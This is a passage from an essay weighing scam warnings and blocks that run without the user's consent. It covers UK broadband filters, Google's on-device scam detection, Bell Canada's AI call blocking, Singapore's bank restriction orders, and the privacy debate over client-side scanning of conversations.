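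British broadband filters are a closer comparison than pensions, though a less clear one. Under a 2013 agreement with the government, the four largest internet providers had to offer every new customer a filter against pornography and other adult material. Customers couldn't skip the question, but "yes" was already selected, so anyone who just clicked "next" got the filter, according to the government notice *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*. Even so, take-up among new customers was 4% at Virgin Media, 5% at BT, 8% at Sky and 36% at TalkTalk, according to the communications regulator's 2014 figures, reported in Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’*. Virgin's figure means little, because it had asked only 35% of its new customers, while the other three had asked all of theirs. Expert Reviews' *Ofcom* blamed engineers who rushed the installation.

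A year later, between 30% and 40% of Sky's customers had the filter, against 14% at TalkTalk, 12% at Virgin and 6% at BT, according to News Sniffer's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*. Sky had begun switching the filter on for customers who ignored its question. This was not an experiment, and the companies' customers may have differed. These figures also cover all customers, while the earlier ones cover only new customers. TalkTalk had offered a similar filter since 2011, and its early lead shows that other things matter too.

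The filter figures suggest that a default has most effect on people who never look at it. Most British customers who had to look at a pre-selected "yes" changed it to "no", but many of those who ignored Sky's request, and so got the filter, kept it. This strengthens the case for default warnings, because an opt-in feature misses people who don't pay attention. It also means that their acceptance of a default is weak evidence that they want it.

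Default security settings have shown larger effects. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports that the company switched on two-step verification, which requires proof of identity besides the password, for over 150 million people and saw a 50% decrease in compromised accounts. But scam warnings differ from two-step verification, which keeps a thief out whatever the account's owner believes. A warning works only if the user believes it, and the user may already trust the scammer, so a default that doubled the number of people with warnings would not necessarily double the number of scams prevented.

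In the United States, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) allowed phone companies to block unwanted calls by default, provided that customers could opt out. The FCC said that inertia kept people out of programs they might have wanted, and that signing them up one by one was costly. But customers had to opt in to blocking every number outside their contact list if that meant giving the list to the phone company. This requirement did not extend to apps that kept the list on the phone. Neither rule covers what people say in a call, but by the same reasoning, analysis that stays on the phone would be a better candidate for a default than analysis that sends conversations elsewhere.

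### Why messages and not calls

If the argument for defaults works for messages, it should also work for calls, yet Google leaves call analysis off by default. Google says in its 2025 white paper, *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?*, that this gives users control, and said in a 2026 update that it keeps them in "total control". That can't explain the difference, because users can turn off message analysis too, and it is hard to see why an off switch would give them enough control over texts but not over calls. Google's other reason is that speech is more ephemeral, which is at least a real difference.

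Perhaps speech feels more private than text. PhoneArena, a technology site, said the call feature was optional because calls are "more personal". Five of the 30 people whom Park and colleagues interviewed had privacy concerns about call analysis even after the researchers explained that everything stayed on the phone. One compared it to "being wiretapped", while admitting to some exaggeration. The researchers treat this partly as a misunderstanding to correct with better explanations, but a person can understand where the processing happens and still dislike having a program follow her conversation. The study did not ask about text messages, though, so it can't show that people mind less when software reads those. Plenty of people also write things they would never say aloud.

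Wiretap law gives a company some reason for caution, since analyzing live speech is more easily seen as interception than analyzing a text that has already arrived. Google has not given this as its reason. It also keeps the call feature off in a dozen countries with different laws, so American law is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The extra processing might also strain phones. Park and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on a Samsung phone from 2017, where it used about 41% of the processor and raised the temperature by nearly 16°C. They then installed the app on participants' own phones, with the AI models running for only half of the participants, and played ordinary recorded speech through 10-minute calls. Overall satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, although more than half of those with the AI running were less happy about overheating when a call came during a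 game. This looks like a minor objection on newer phones.

A better reason to leave call alerts off by default is that they are more disruptive than labels on texts. A user can look at a label when she chooses and reread the message before deciding what to do. An alert during a call sounds while someone is talking, and she has to judge it at once with the other person listening. If Google's call feature were on by default, doctors' receptionists and delivery drivers would also hear its beep from many strangers who didn't know their phones were making it.

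These objections are to the feature's noise, and a company could answer some of them by making it quieter. It might show a silent on-screen warning by default and add the tone and vibration only for users who ask for them. The beep is harder to drop because it is the only notice the caller gets. So there is a fair case for different defaults, but it is based on how the call feature behaves and whom it affects, and hardly at all on the argument about control.

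### What people say they want

In June 2026, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 58% of American adults reported daily scam attempts and 17% had lost money to a scam. AARP, the American organisation for older people, surveyed 1,888 adults aged 50 and over in June 2025, and 86% thought Congress should do more to stop scam calls. Hiya, which sells call protection and so has a commercial interest in the result, surveyed more than 12,000 consumers in 2026. Its *Subscribers believe mobile network operators should protect them against voice fraud* reports that 31% gave mobile operators the main responsibility for stopping phone scams, 21% the government and 20% technology companies.

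These numbers give little support to default warnings, because someone may want Congress to punish robocallers and still object to software monitoring his calls. The interviews by Park and colleagues are more relevant because they described the actual technology. Most participants were willing to use it or recommend it, but much of this support was for its use by other people. Seventeen would recommend it to people they thought vulnerable, such as their parents, while thirteen were sure that they were too young to fall for such a call themselves. Five of those thirteen said outright that they would not use it. Nobody in the study was older than 53, so it did not include the views of the parents.

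WTOP's *Survey* (2026) describes a U.S. News poll of 1,252 American adults in which many said they could detect scams, even though a majority thought AI was making scams harder to identify. Overconfidence strengthens the case for having warnings on by default, because people who wrongly think they are immune have no reason to look for protection. The argument isn't conclusive, because some confident people can in fact detect scams.

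### Silence, self-interest and insult

None of this makes silence consent. Thaler and Sunstein mostly argue that employees would agree to save if they thought about it, and that any default steers people. They point out that no law of nature sets pension contributions at zero for people who say nothing. Private conversation is different. No program judged it before, so it had an obvious default, and turning on analysis changes that. The change is smaller for texts, which spam filters were already checking. Still, a company that turns on warnings by default should admit that it is acting for its users' good without having asked them, rather than say that they agreed.

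An essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, objects to the claim that paternalism is inevitable, which it regards as a framing meant to stop people resisting. It also warns that small steps add up. Automatic enrolment in a pension could lead to compulsory minimum contributions and then to no opt-out at all, with each step looking like a reasonable compromise. Something slightly like this happened with call blocking. In 2015 the FCC referred to opt-in programs, and four years later it encouraged phone companies to make them the default for existing customers. Customers could still opt out, however, and libertarian paternalism depends on that option. The sensible response is to justify each step separately, so that nobody treats a user's tolerance of warnings as support for blocks.

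Unlike a cafeteria director selling fruit, Google has a good deal to gain from warnings, which can make its phones more attractive than Apple's. Leaving a feature off can also serve a company by sparing it lawsuits. Sunstein and Thaler reply that ill-motivated plans are less dangerous if people can reject them, but people can only reject a plan they know about. The FCC's conditions for default call blocking offer more protection. Phone companies must explain in plain language how the program decides which calls to block, what wanted calls it may block and how to opt out. The agency also expected them to give callers somewhere to complain about mistakes. Phone makers could do the same for warnings. Independent tests of the warnings' error rates would protect even users who never read the explanation.

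Warnings also change what people do. Google's white paper reports that labelling incoming calls as suspected spam cut the answer rate by 34%. That is usually the intention, but in a Google survey of 551 Americans in 2023, 31% said they had missed at least one important call in the previous three months because of a wrong spam label. A user who never chose the labels has more reason to complain about such a mistake than one who asked for them.

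Some of the harm is harder to count. A woman who sees "Likely scam" beside messages from a man she has grown fond of may feel foolish and stop talking about him. A landlord whose honest text about a deposit sets off a warning may never find out why the tenant stopped replying. Better wording would help both of them. For example, "Scammers often ask for a deposit before a viewing" describes the request without judging the landlord. Marking good calls insults nobody, and Google found that people answered unknown numbers 20% more often when carriers had verified the call's origin, though a caller with a verified origin may still be dishonest.

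### Asking everyone at set-up

A phone could require its owner to accept or decline scam warnings before setup can finish. This forced choice seems a fair compromise, since it reaches people who never open their settings and doesn't treat silence as consent. Thaler and Sunstein thought it was still a little paternalistic, because some people would rather not choose. In the pension studies, forced choice produced more enrolment than opt-in but less than automatic enrolment.

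Asking people to choose could leave far fewer of them with warnings than turning the warnings on by default. British internet filters came with an unavoidable question and a pre-selected "yes", and most new customers still refused them. Scam warnings might do better, because they hide no content and are useful in homes without children. But a 25-year-old who thinks only old people fall for scams would probably decline, and his explicit answer would rest on a mistake. Unless the question included information about the risk and how often the warnings are wrong, his answer would be no better a guide to what he wants than his failure to change a default.

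A question asked at set-up may not reach the person it concerns. Virgin's engineers hurried through installations, and most customers never saw the question. A son setting up his mother's phone may also hurry, and answer for her. Herrera, Van Sickle and Podhradsky (2024), in *Bridging the Protection Gap*, note that older adults are often slow to adopt new technology and rely on others for help with it. The paper's cases are invented, but this description fits many families. Asking after the first call from a stranger, instead of at set-up, would be more likely to reach the mother herself.

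A plain yes or no may also be too crude. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting each user decide how much a phone removes from a conversation before sending it to a scam detector in the cloud. At one setting, "Hello, is this Wang?" would reach the cloud as "Hello, is this [Name]?", and at a stricter one as little more than a count of the names and questions it contained. Stricter settings protect more privacy but may make detection less accurate. Few people would want to weigh that trade-off while setting up a phone, and someone would still have to choose the default setting.

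The same problem remains for anyone who closes the question without answering. ISPreview's *Broadband ISP Subscribers Shun Adult UK Internet Content Filters* (2015) reported that Sky took no answer as a yes, and that its spokesperson called the "on" setting "the safest one for all", although only 8% of Sky's new customers had taken the filter the year before. For warnings on texts from strangers, with all the processing done on the phone, it is reasonable to guess that no answer means yes. For live calls, where the other person hears a beep, it would be better to leave the feature off and ask again.

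## The case for blocking without the user's agreement

A warning fails if the person who sees it carries on anyway. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a minister's speech to Singapore's parliament, describes a 33-year-old man who believed he was in a relationship with someone he had met on a dating platform. He put S$200,000 into an investment that this person recommended. Banks and the police intervened, but he refused to believe he was dealing with a scammer and tried to borrow more from his parents. The police needed several attempts to convince him. A "Likely scam" label would probably have done no better. Supporters of blocking conclude that a company or the state should sometimes stop a contact or a payment, whatever the user wants at that moment.

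Their case rests partly on timing. Sun said that by the time such victims realised the truth, scammers had moved the money out of Singapore. A customer who misses a genuine call from her bank can usually ring back, but she may never recover savings she has sent abroad.

A caller can also persuade the user to ignore a warning. The Android Developers Blog (2024) noted that fraudsters use urgency to talk people into switching off safeguards and ignoring warnings. The phone shows its warning once, and the caller can then explain it away, perhaps by saying that the bank's secure line always triggers it. A block gives the caller much less opportunity to persuade the user.

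Blocking can also protect other people. Sun pointed out that spouses, children and parents often have to support a victim afterwards, and that some victims ask the government for money. Mill allowed the use of power to prevent harm to others, so this argument appeals even to people who dislike paternalism. But it needs a limit, because a man who spends his savings on a failing restaurant also hurts his family, and hardly anyone thinks his bank should stop him. Fraud is different because someone is committing a crime against the victim.

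### Bell Canada's billion blocked calls

Canadian law forbids phone companies from controlling the content, or influencing the meaning or purpose, of the calls they carry without approval from the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). The regulator treats call blocking as requiring this approval. In 2019 Bell Canada asked for permission to use AI to block fraudulent calls. The regulator allowed a 90-day trial (CRTC, 2020) and later made the permission permanent (CRTC, 2021).

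Bell's software looks for anomalies in network traffic that suggest fraud. Bell reviews each anomaly and, if it verifies the fraud, blocks later calls connected with it. The AI doesn't block anything by itself, and the first calls in a new scam may get through. Bell kept its methods secret so that fraudsters couldn't study them, though participants in the proceedings could learn more if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. One target was the "Wangiri" scam, in which a caller rings briefly and hangs up in the hope that people will call back an expensive number. A company can detect this scam without listening to any calls, because thousands of very short calls come from one source.

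Between 15 July 2020 and 16 October 2021, Bell blocked 1,120,372,443 calls, or about 2.4 million a day. Complaints to Bell and the regulator about fraudulent calls fell significantly. According to Bell, 38% of the blocked calls were passing through its network to other companies' customers.

The Internet Society's Canadian chapter wanted the system to be opt-in. Bell replied that this was technologically impossible, because the system worked at a level of the network where it couldn't tell which company served most recipients. The CRTC accepted this, and counted it as an advantage that blocking would protect every company's customers and reduce congestion. But people may still have a claim to a choice even if this particular system can't offer one. Fenwick McKelvey and Reza Rajabiun, who opposed the application, suggested flagging suspicious calls for consumers instead of blocking them.

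Neither the caller nor the person called gets notice of a block. Bell also had no plans to tell its customers that the system existed, because it saw no benefit in doing so. The CRTC agreed that notice was unnecessary, because customers did not need to do anything to keep their legitimate calls from being blocked. This is a narrow view of what notice is for, since people may reasonably want to know that a company decides which calls reach them, even if they can only complain about it.

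The regulator, the CRTC, was stricter about privacy. Bell said that it analysed aggregate data that did not identify individuals, and the CRTC noted that phone companies already collect such data to run their networks. The CRTC still barred Bell from using personal or confidential information from the system for anything except blocking. However, it refused requests for independent assessments of the system's algorithm and its effects on privacy. Bell had assessed the privacy effects itself but had not assessed the algorithm.

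Permanent approval came with other conditions. Each year, Bell must report how many calls it blocked each month and how long it took, on average, to block a call after detecting an anomaly. It must tell the regulator about changes to the AI within 60 days, and the approval doesn't cover changes to the system's basic structure or to its safeguards against wrong blocks. Bell must also give other phone companies a phone number and email address for complaints. During the trial, Bell had 24 hours to resolve a complaint about a wrongly blocked call, but now it has two business days to report on the complaint to the other company and the regulator.

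### Hanging up on a false bank

Android's verified financial calls feature addresses a narrower problem, callers who make a bank's real number appear on the victim's screen. It checks whether the bank is really calling through the bank's app, which the customer must have installed and signed in to. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced the feature in May for phones running Android 11 or later, beginning with customers of Revolut, Itaú and Nubank.

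Banks can also mark some numbers as inbound-only, which means customers can call them but the bank never calls from them. A call that appears to come from such a number is fake whatever the caller says. It is hard to think of better evidence for a block, and the phone ends the call.

Google has described the rule for other numbers in two ways. According to its May announcement, the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank is not calling, but according to its help page, the phone ends the call if the bank "can't confirm the call is genuine". If a bank's systems failed while its fraud team was calling a customer about a stolen card, the call would continue under the May rule but end under the help page's rule. A definite "no" from the bank justifies a block much better than a missing answer does, and Google should make clear which one its phones require.

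The customer could at least find out if the phone had ended a genuine call by mistake. The phone notifies her that it has blocked a potentially fraudulent call, and she can ring the number on her bank card to check. If the call was genuine, she has lost a few minutes.

Monzo, a British bank, had earlier built a check that customers ran themselves. The Android Developers Blog explained that a customer who got a call from someone claiming to be from Monzo could open the app to see whether the claim was true. This respects her choice completely, but it works only if she already has doubts, which a good impostor tries to prevent from the start. The automatic check also protects a customer who suspects nothing.

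Google says that fake numbers help drive fraud that costs an estimated $980 million a year worldwide. The share of this fraud that the new feature prevents is unknown. Banco do Brasil, one of the participating banks, told Pogorelec that the work with Google had already produced "meaningful results", but gave no figures.

### Settings that lock during a call

Some phone scams succeed only if the victim changes something on the phone, so Android locks certain settings during calls with people outside the user's contacts. *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) lists locks on Play Protect, accessibility services and Developer options, as well as a ban on installing an app for the first time from outside Google's store. Accessibility permissions exist for people with disabilities, but they can let a malicious app take control of the phone and steal banking information.

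Few people need to make any of these changes while talking to a stranger, so the lock is a light burden for nearly everyone.

The block also ends with the call, so a user who still wants the change can hang up and make it. This short delay separates her from the person giving instructions. A scammer can tell her to hang up, change the setting and wait for another call, but that gives her a few minutes alone to wonder why her bank would want this.

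The delay is worse for some people than for others. Suppose a blind man with a new phone rings a support line for help turning on a screen reader, which reads the display aloud. If the lock applies, he has to hang up on the helper before he can turn the screen reader on. Android 17's Advanced Protection, an optional set of stricter defences, removes accessibility access only from apps that are not labelled as accessibility tools. Google may be able to use the same label to let genuine tools through during calls, provided it checks who is allowed to use the label.

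Other Android blocks restrict apps instead of people. Android hides one-time passwords in text messages from most apps for three hours, and Pogorelec reported that it would also stop apps from turning on call forwarding in the background. During screen sharing, Android blanks out login fields and payment screens. The user can still read her own messages and use her bank, so a defender of autonomy has little to object to.

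### When the victim insists on paying

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act goes much further by letting the police restrict a person's bank accounts to stop them from paying a scammer. It came into effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Police officers make the decision and no detector is involved, but the law openly addresses what to do about someone who has heard the evidence and still wants to go ahead, a problem that phone makers have mostly avoided.

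Sun gave the example of a 64-year-old woman who fell in love online with a man who said he was working on an oil rig. He promised to come to Singapore and marry her when the project ended. For about two years he asked for money for equipment and his workers' wages, and she sent it. The police and her family told her it was a scam, but she kept paying. She had lost about S$400,000 before the police convinced her. Until the Act, neither the police nor her bank had the legal power to stop the transfers.

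Sun also reported that victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of scam reports from January to September 2024, and that these cases accounted for 94% of losses. Better passwords would therefore not solve most of the problem. The figures don't measure how many victims refuse to believe the police, because most of those who made transfers may have done so before anyone warned them.

Under the Act, an officer can issue a restriction order if there is reason to believe that someone will give money to a scammer and the order is necessary to protect that person. The order suspends the person's bank accounts, cash machine access and credit. It normally goes to Singapore's seven most important retail banks, and to others if the police suspect the victim will use them.

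The government built in four safeguards:

- The police must treat an order as a last resort. They might not issue one if, for example, the victim agreed to let a trusted brother or sister monitor his transactions through a joint account.
- An order lasts at most 30 days. The police can extend it up to five times, for 180 days in all.
- The person can apply for money for daily expenses, medical bills and insurance.
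- The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force in the meantime.

About 90% of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals. A minority worried about intrusion and individual autonomy, and some members of parliament raised the same concerns. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) supported the bill but argued that people should be able to opt out, since the money was theirs. To keep scammers from exploiting the opt-out, she proposed requiring an in-person request, counselling and a 30-day wait. In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Lim (2025) called for a right to opt out in advance or to name trusted relatives as administrators.

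In her reply, Sun said that the government had balanced protection against autonomy by making the orders temporary and a last resort. She said the state could not "handhold the victim indefinitely", and anyone who went on paying after 180 days would bear the responsibility. This answers the charge that the police could control a person's money for ever, but it doesn't really answer Poa and Lim. A woman who opted out calmly, years before she met any scammer, would have made the kind of considered choice that a person in the middle of a fraud can't make. The better reply is that patient fraudsters would tell their victims to opt out. A 30-day wait would stop a caller who wants money this afternoon, but it wouldn't stop someone like the man on the oil rig, who kept his story going for two years.

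Sun expected the police to issue five to ten orders a month, which would have meant at least about 40 by 15 February 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) counted 12 by that date. The police may be using the power sparingly, or the threat of an order may help them persuade people. They may also be missing cases.

Of the 12 orders, the police lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay. Two ran for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force. The ministry did not report whether the two people whose orders ran out then sent more money. If they did, the orders only postponed their losses.

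The orders also interfere with ordinary banking. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. Sun had wanted to exempt automatic bill payments and joint accounts that need every holder's approval for a transaction, but the banks said this would be hard. An order to protect a husband can therefore restrict an account he shares with his wife, even if she hasn't been deceived, though the government promised to notify her and help her get money. In 2026 the ministry decided not to give priority to milder restrictions, such as a limit on transfers, because banks would have to make significant changes to their systems. The decision is understandable with so few orders, but some people lose the ordinary use of their accounts when a daily limit might have been enough.

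The dozen or so orders under the Act are also too few to explain much of Singapore's recent improvement. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, reported that scam losses fell by 17.9% to about S$411 million in the first half of 2026, with about 16,800 cases. Sun had said that the law might not significantly reduce the total, but that it would save some people and their families a great deal of pain.

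### Whose choice a block overrides

No software reads or listens to conversations in any of these four cases. The evidence comes from other sources, and how the user can get around the block varies a good deal from case to case.

| What the block stops | Evidence for it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that Bell links to fraud | Patterns in network traffic, followed by a review | Nothing at the time |
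| Calls that falsely show a bank's number | The bank's app, or a list of numbers the bank never calls from | Ring the bank |
| Risky changes to a phone's settings | A call with an unsaved number is in progress | Hang up, then make the change |
| Payments to a suspected scammer in Singapore | A police investigation | Apply for living expenses, appeal, or wait up to 180 days |

Blocking an impostor is hardly paternalistic. A woman who answers because her screen shows her bank's number has agreed to talk to her bank. If her phone hangs up on a stranger who has faked that number, it takes away nothing she chose. The caller loses a chance to deceive her, but he had no right to it.

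Much the same is true of Bell's system when it correctly blocks a fraudulent call. Most people would not choose to hear from a fraudster, and stopping fraudsters prevents harm to others, which is the reason Mill accepted for interference. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires acting only for the recipient's good, but Bell also benefits from a less congested network and fewer complaints. Blocking does stop the few people who enjoy wasting scammers' time from doing so, but this is a minor interference. The serious interference is mistakenly blocking a legitimate call, such as one from a daughter or a clinic.

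The settings lock is different because it blocks what the user does on her own phone. It applies even when nobody is deceiving her, such as when a new colleague whose number she hasn't saved calls to help her test an app. This is mild paternalism. Feinberg accepted a short delay to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and here the delay lasts only until she hangs up.

Singapore's orders interfere most, since they stop a person from spending his own money after he has said clearly what he wants. This is soft paternalism if a choice based on a lie doesn't count as his own, and hard paternalism if it does. The government also cited the harm to families and public funds. Those harms are real, but the Act allows an order only when it is necessary to protect the individual, so each order has to be justified mainly by the need to protect him.

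### Who pays when a scam gets through

A company that loses nothing when a scam succeeds, but faces an angry customer or a lawsuit when it stops an honest payment, will tend to show a warning instead of blocking. Legislators can change this by making companies pay for scams they miss, by protecting companies that block honest contacts by mistake, or both.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. They must also have internal policies against scams and a way for customers to complain. Fines can exceed A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it. The first candidates the government named were banks, phone companies and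 some digital platforms, including messaging services.

The Act also protects companies from civil claims when they disrupt a suspected scam while still investigating it. Suppose a bank holds a customer's payment because another bank has reported the receiving account. The customer can't sue over the delay if the bank acted in good faith, within the law and in proportion to the evidence. The protection lasts up to 28 days and ends earlier if the bank reaches a conclusion. If the payment turns out to be legitimate, the bank must promptly reverse the hold where practicable.

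This combination gives companies a strong reason to block more, as intended, and it will probably save some people from ruin. But the extra caution harms others. A small shop might wait three weeks for a payment it needs for wages, and have no claim against the bank if its mistake was reasonable. The requirement that blocking be proportionate helps, since a bank could hold one suspicious payment without freezing the shop's whole account.

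Singapore has used a more limited version. Banks that follow a restriction order with reasonable care and in good faith are immune from liability, and a bank that disobeys one without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$3,000. For phishing scams, Singapore's regulators proposed that banks and phone companies repay victims if the companies had breached their own duties, according to MustShareNews' *Jamus Lim Proposes Scam Victims Should Only Bear S$100 Or S$500*. Jamus Lim called this unfair because much of the burden stayed with consumers, and wanted to cap a victim's share at S$100 or S$500. A cap that low would give banks a much stronger motive to block, because they would have to pay for scams they had missed through no fault of their own.

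### Errors that nobody sees

Bell's record of no confirmed errors is less reassuring than it sounds, because a wrongly blocked call is hard to detect. Suppose its system wrongly links a clinic's number to a fraud. The receptionist rings a patient, hears a busy tone and tries again later. The patient doesn't know that anyone called. If the clinic uses another phone company, only the calls that pass through Bell's network fail, so the fault looks random. The error can be confirmed only if the receptionist suspects a fault and reports it, the clinic's phone company traces it to Bell, and Bell investigates.

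McKelvey and Rajabiun told the CRTC that the zero probably reflected this cumbersome process, and that the true error rate could be much higher. The CRTC conceded that some errors might have gone unconfirmed. It had also examined how Bell verified fraud before blocking, and on that basis it judged the risk "extremely low". That judgment may well be right, but the public can't check it because part of the examination was confidential.

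Even a very low error rate matters at this scale. Marc Nanni, another opponent, estimated before the trial that 0.2% of blocks would be wrong, an estimate Bell disputed. At that rate, Bell would have blocked about 2.2 million legitimate calls by October 2021. At a rate a thousand times lower, it would have blocked about 2,200, and some of those could have been from hospitals.

A fraudster may also fake a number that belongs to somebody else. A system that correctly detects the fraud and blocks the number can then cut off its owner, who has done nothing wrong and has no reason to suspect what has happened. Better detection of fraudulent patterns would not help her unless the system could also tell her calls from the fraudster's.

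Blocked callers therefore need to find out about the block. Bell could replace the busy tone with a short recorded message saying that a fraud filter had stopped the call and giving the number of a complaints line. Bell feared that easier unblocking would help fraudsters evade the system, and some would certainly try the complaints line. But fraudsters would learn little from the message, since someone who hears a busy tone on every call will soon guess why. Bell could also have an independent auditor contact a random sample of the owners of blocked numbers, to find errors that no one had complained about.

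Google's bank check handles this better, because the recipient gets a notification and the bank can see if its calls keep failing. Singapore's orders are not silent either, but appeals go to the head of the police force that issued the order. Sun said a person could submit proof that the other party was legitimate. An honest fiancé abroad would have to rely on the account holder to submit that proof.

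The problem grows when software gives the instructions. In September 2026 Singapore's parliament debated a bill that would create new orders to limit services and disable accounts. In *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026), the opposition member asked the government to publish yearly figures for these orders, including the error rates of automated directives, the number of appeals and the average time taken to resolve false positives. Bell's public conditions require yearly totals of blocked calls but no estimate of how many were legitimate. A regulator that lets a company block people without asking them should also require that estimate and set a deadline for restoring service to callers blocked by mistake. The 24-hour limit from Bell's trial would be a reasonable starting point.

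## The case against letting software judge private conversations

Scam Detection listens to what people say on a call, which Bell's filter and Google's bank check never do. Some security researchers think no phone should carry software that can do this, even if the owner asks for it and it only warns her. A program that can recognise a scammer's script could also be trained to recognise other kinds of talk, and the person who switched it on doesn't decide what it will look for in future.

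The dispute intensified on 14 May 2024, when Google demonstrated call analysis at its annual developer conference. Critics objected even though Google said that the analysis would happen entirely on the phone and that users would have to opt in. Lomas (2024) collected their reactions for the news site TechCrunch the next day, in *Google’s call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn*.

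Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, called Google's scam-detection feature "incredibly dangerous" because it prepared the way for centrally controlled scanning on every device. She said it was "a short step" from detecting scams to detecting the speech patterns of people who seek reproductive care, offer LGBTQ resources or blow the whistle on a technology company. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, wrote that Google was building infrastructure that "regulators and legislators will desire to abuse".

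Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described how scanning might be made compulsory. AI models would check people's texts and calls and report illicit behaviour. Service providers would carry a message only if it came with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the phone had run the check but would not reveal the message's contents. Apps that users can modify would stop working, since they could remove the scanner. Green thought the technology would be efficient enough for this within a decade at most.

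Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, welcomed the scam feature and said that on-device detection was great for privacy. But the demonstration worried him, because a phone that can follow a call and warn about fraud could also warn about speech that somebody considers undesirable, and then block or report it.

All four feared that the scam detector could lead to spying, though none said that the detector itself would spy on anyone. *More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post in the online Privacy Forum, argued that once Google has a way to listen, a government or court can order it to listen for something else, such as the word "abortion", on one person's phone or across a whole country.

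### Only an update away

Fourteen computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern encryption, had made the general argument in October 2021. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) examined client-side scanning, which checks content on a person's device before the device encrypts it or after it decrypts it. Governments wanted this because end-to-end encryption prevents everyone except the sender and recipient, including the company that carries the message, from reading it. A scanner on the phone can read messages without breaking the encryption. The researchers considered this a form of bulk interception, spread across millions of devices.

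They argued that very little would keep such a scanner to its original purpose. Software that searches phones for illegal pictures could search for other pictures if somebody changed its list of targets, and for speech or text after an update. A company that decides to limit the search can reverse that decision, and a government can overrule it. The researchers expected new demands, some for respectable reasons. A court might order phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to block material they claimed as theirs.

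Outsiders would struggle to notice a change, because phone operating systems are hard to inspect and the list of targets might be secret. Updates can be used against the people who install them, as happened with EncroChat, a chat app that drug dealers used. French and Dutch police took over its update server and sent users a doctored version that made their messages easy to intercept. Many people would applaud the police for this, but the same method would work against anyone whose phone accepts updates.

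Governments are one danger, but a corrupt employee, a foreign intelligence service or a violent partner with access to the family's phones could also subvert a scanner. The risk from a violent partner applies directly to fraud protection. If a phone can alert a trusted contact about suspicious calls, a controlling husband may name himself as the contact and learn that his wife has been talking to a women's refuge.

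It is unclear whether the 2021 argument covers scam warnings. Abelson and colleagues distinguished client-side scanning, which works against the user, from antivirus software and ad blockers, which protect the user. By that standard, Google's detector looks like antivirus software. But they also described scanners that only show a notice asking the user to reconsider, and said their analysis held no matter who received the notice. A scam warning fits that description too. The two passages are compatible if the first is about what a program does now and the second is about what it could become. On that reading, a fraud detector may be harmless today and still add to the risk.

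The user's consent doesn't remove that risk, because much of it falls on other people. A woman who turns on Scam Detection has made a sensible decision about her own calls, but she can't decide for everyone else that phones should carry software that can follow and judge speech. Only some Pixel and Samsung phones can run the call feature so far, but Android runs on about three-quarters of the world's smartphones. A government that wanted to use such software would need Google's cooperation and could ignore a user's settings.

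### Whom the software works for

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi thought the critics had "jumped the gun". In *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024), he argued that a scanner's danger depends on where it sends its results. He had campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to search iPhones for child abuse images, but Apple had designed that system from the start to report users to the company and the police, while Google's detector reported nothing to anyone. He called Green's prediction speculative, and saw no sign that anyone was building a system that required proof of scanning. Local scanning was also decades old. Apple Mail reads messages to find spam, and Apple's photo software recognises faces, places and pets.

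The spam filter is only a partial precedent. Kobeissi said that Google's model was merely more sophisticated, but that sophistication is much of what makes it easy to repurpose. A filter trained on junk mail can't find trade union organisers until somebody retrains it, whereas a general language model might need only new instructions. Kobeissi made a stronger argument when he asked for evidence that anyone planned such a change, though a critic could reply that the evidence may appear only after the software is on a billion phones.

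In another reply, *Important Note*, the security engineer Alec Muffett rates software green, amber or red according to whom it serves and whether users can avoid it or choose an alternative. Software that directly serves the user, such as a spelling checker, is green. Software that serves the company running the service, such as a check for abusive accounts, is amber if it leaves private messages private and people who dislike it can go elsewhere. Software is red if it compromises end-to-end privacy, or if it serves the state or an abstract cause such as national security. Users often can't avoid red software without attracting suspicion. A green or amber feature can turn red if the law makes it compulsory.

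Muffett rated Google's call detector green, but only if it sent no logs, records or other signals off the phone. He accepted that governments could demand these later, and said people should watch for such demands and resist them. He also thought that calling every helpful feature client-side scanning helped those who want to end private messaging. A child-safety advocate had already described WhatsApp's simple check for phishing links as a kind of scanning. If people accept that scanning is already happening, it is easier to argue that companies might as well send everything to the police.

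The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Olejnik said that the technology had so far been "for the better". Kobeissi found the fear of function creep (the gradual use of a system for new purposes) "somewhat reasonable", and he opposed the scanning laws that the critics feared. They disagree mainly about how likely function creep is and whether people could stop it later.

The events of the past two and a half years provide some evidence on that disagreement. If the critics were right, one would expect detectors to look for more kinds of content, opt-in features to become defaults, and software to send conversations off the phone. Results would go to people other than the user, and the law would eventually require companies to scan conversations.

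### Apple's plan to search iPhones

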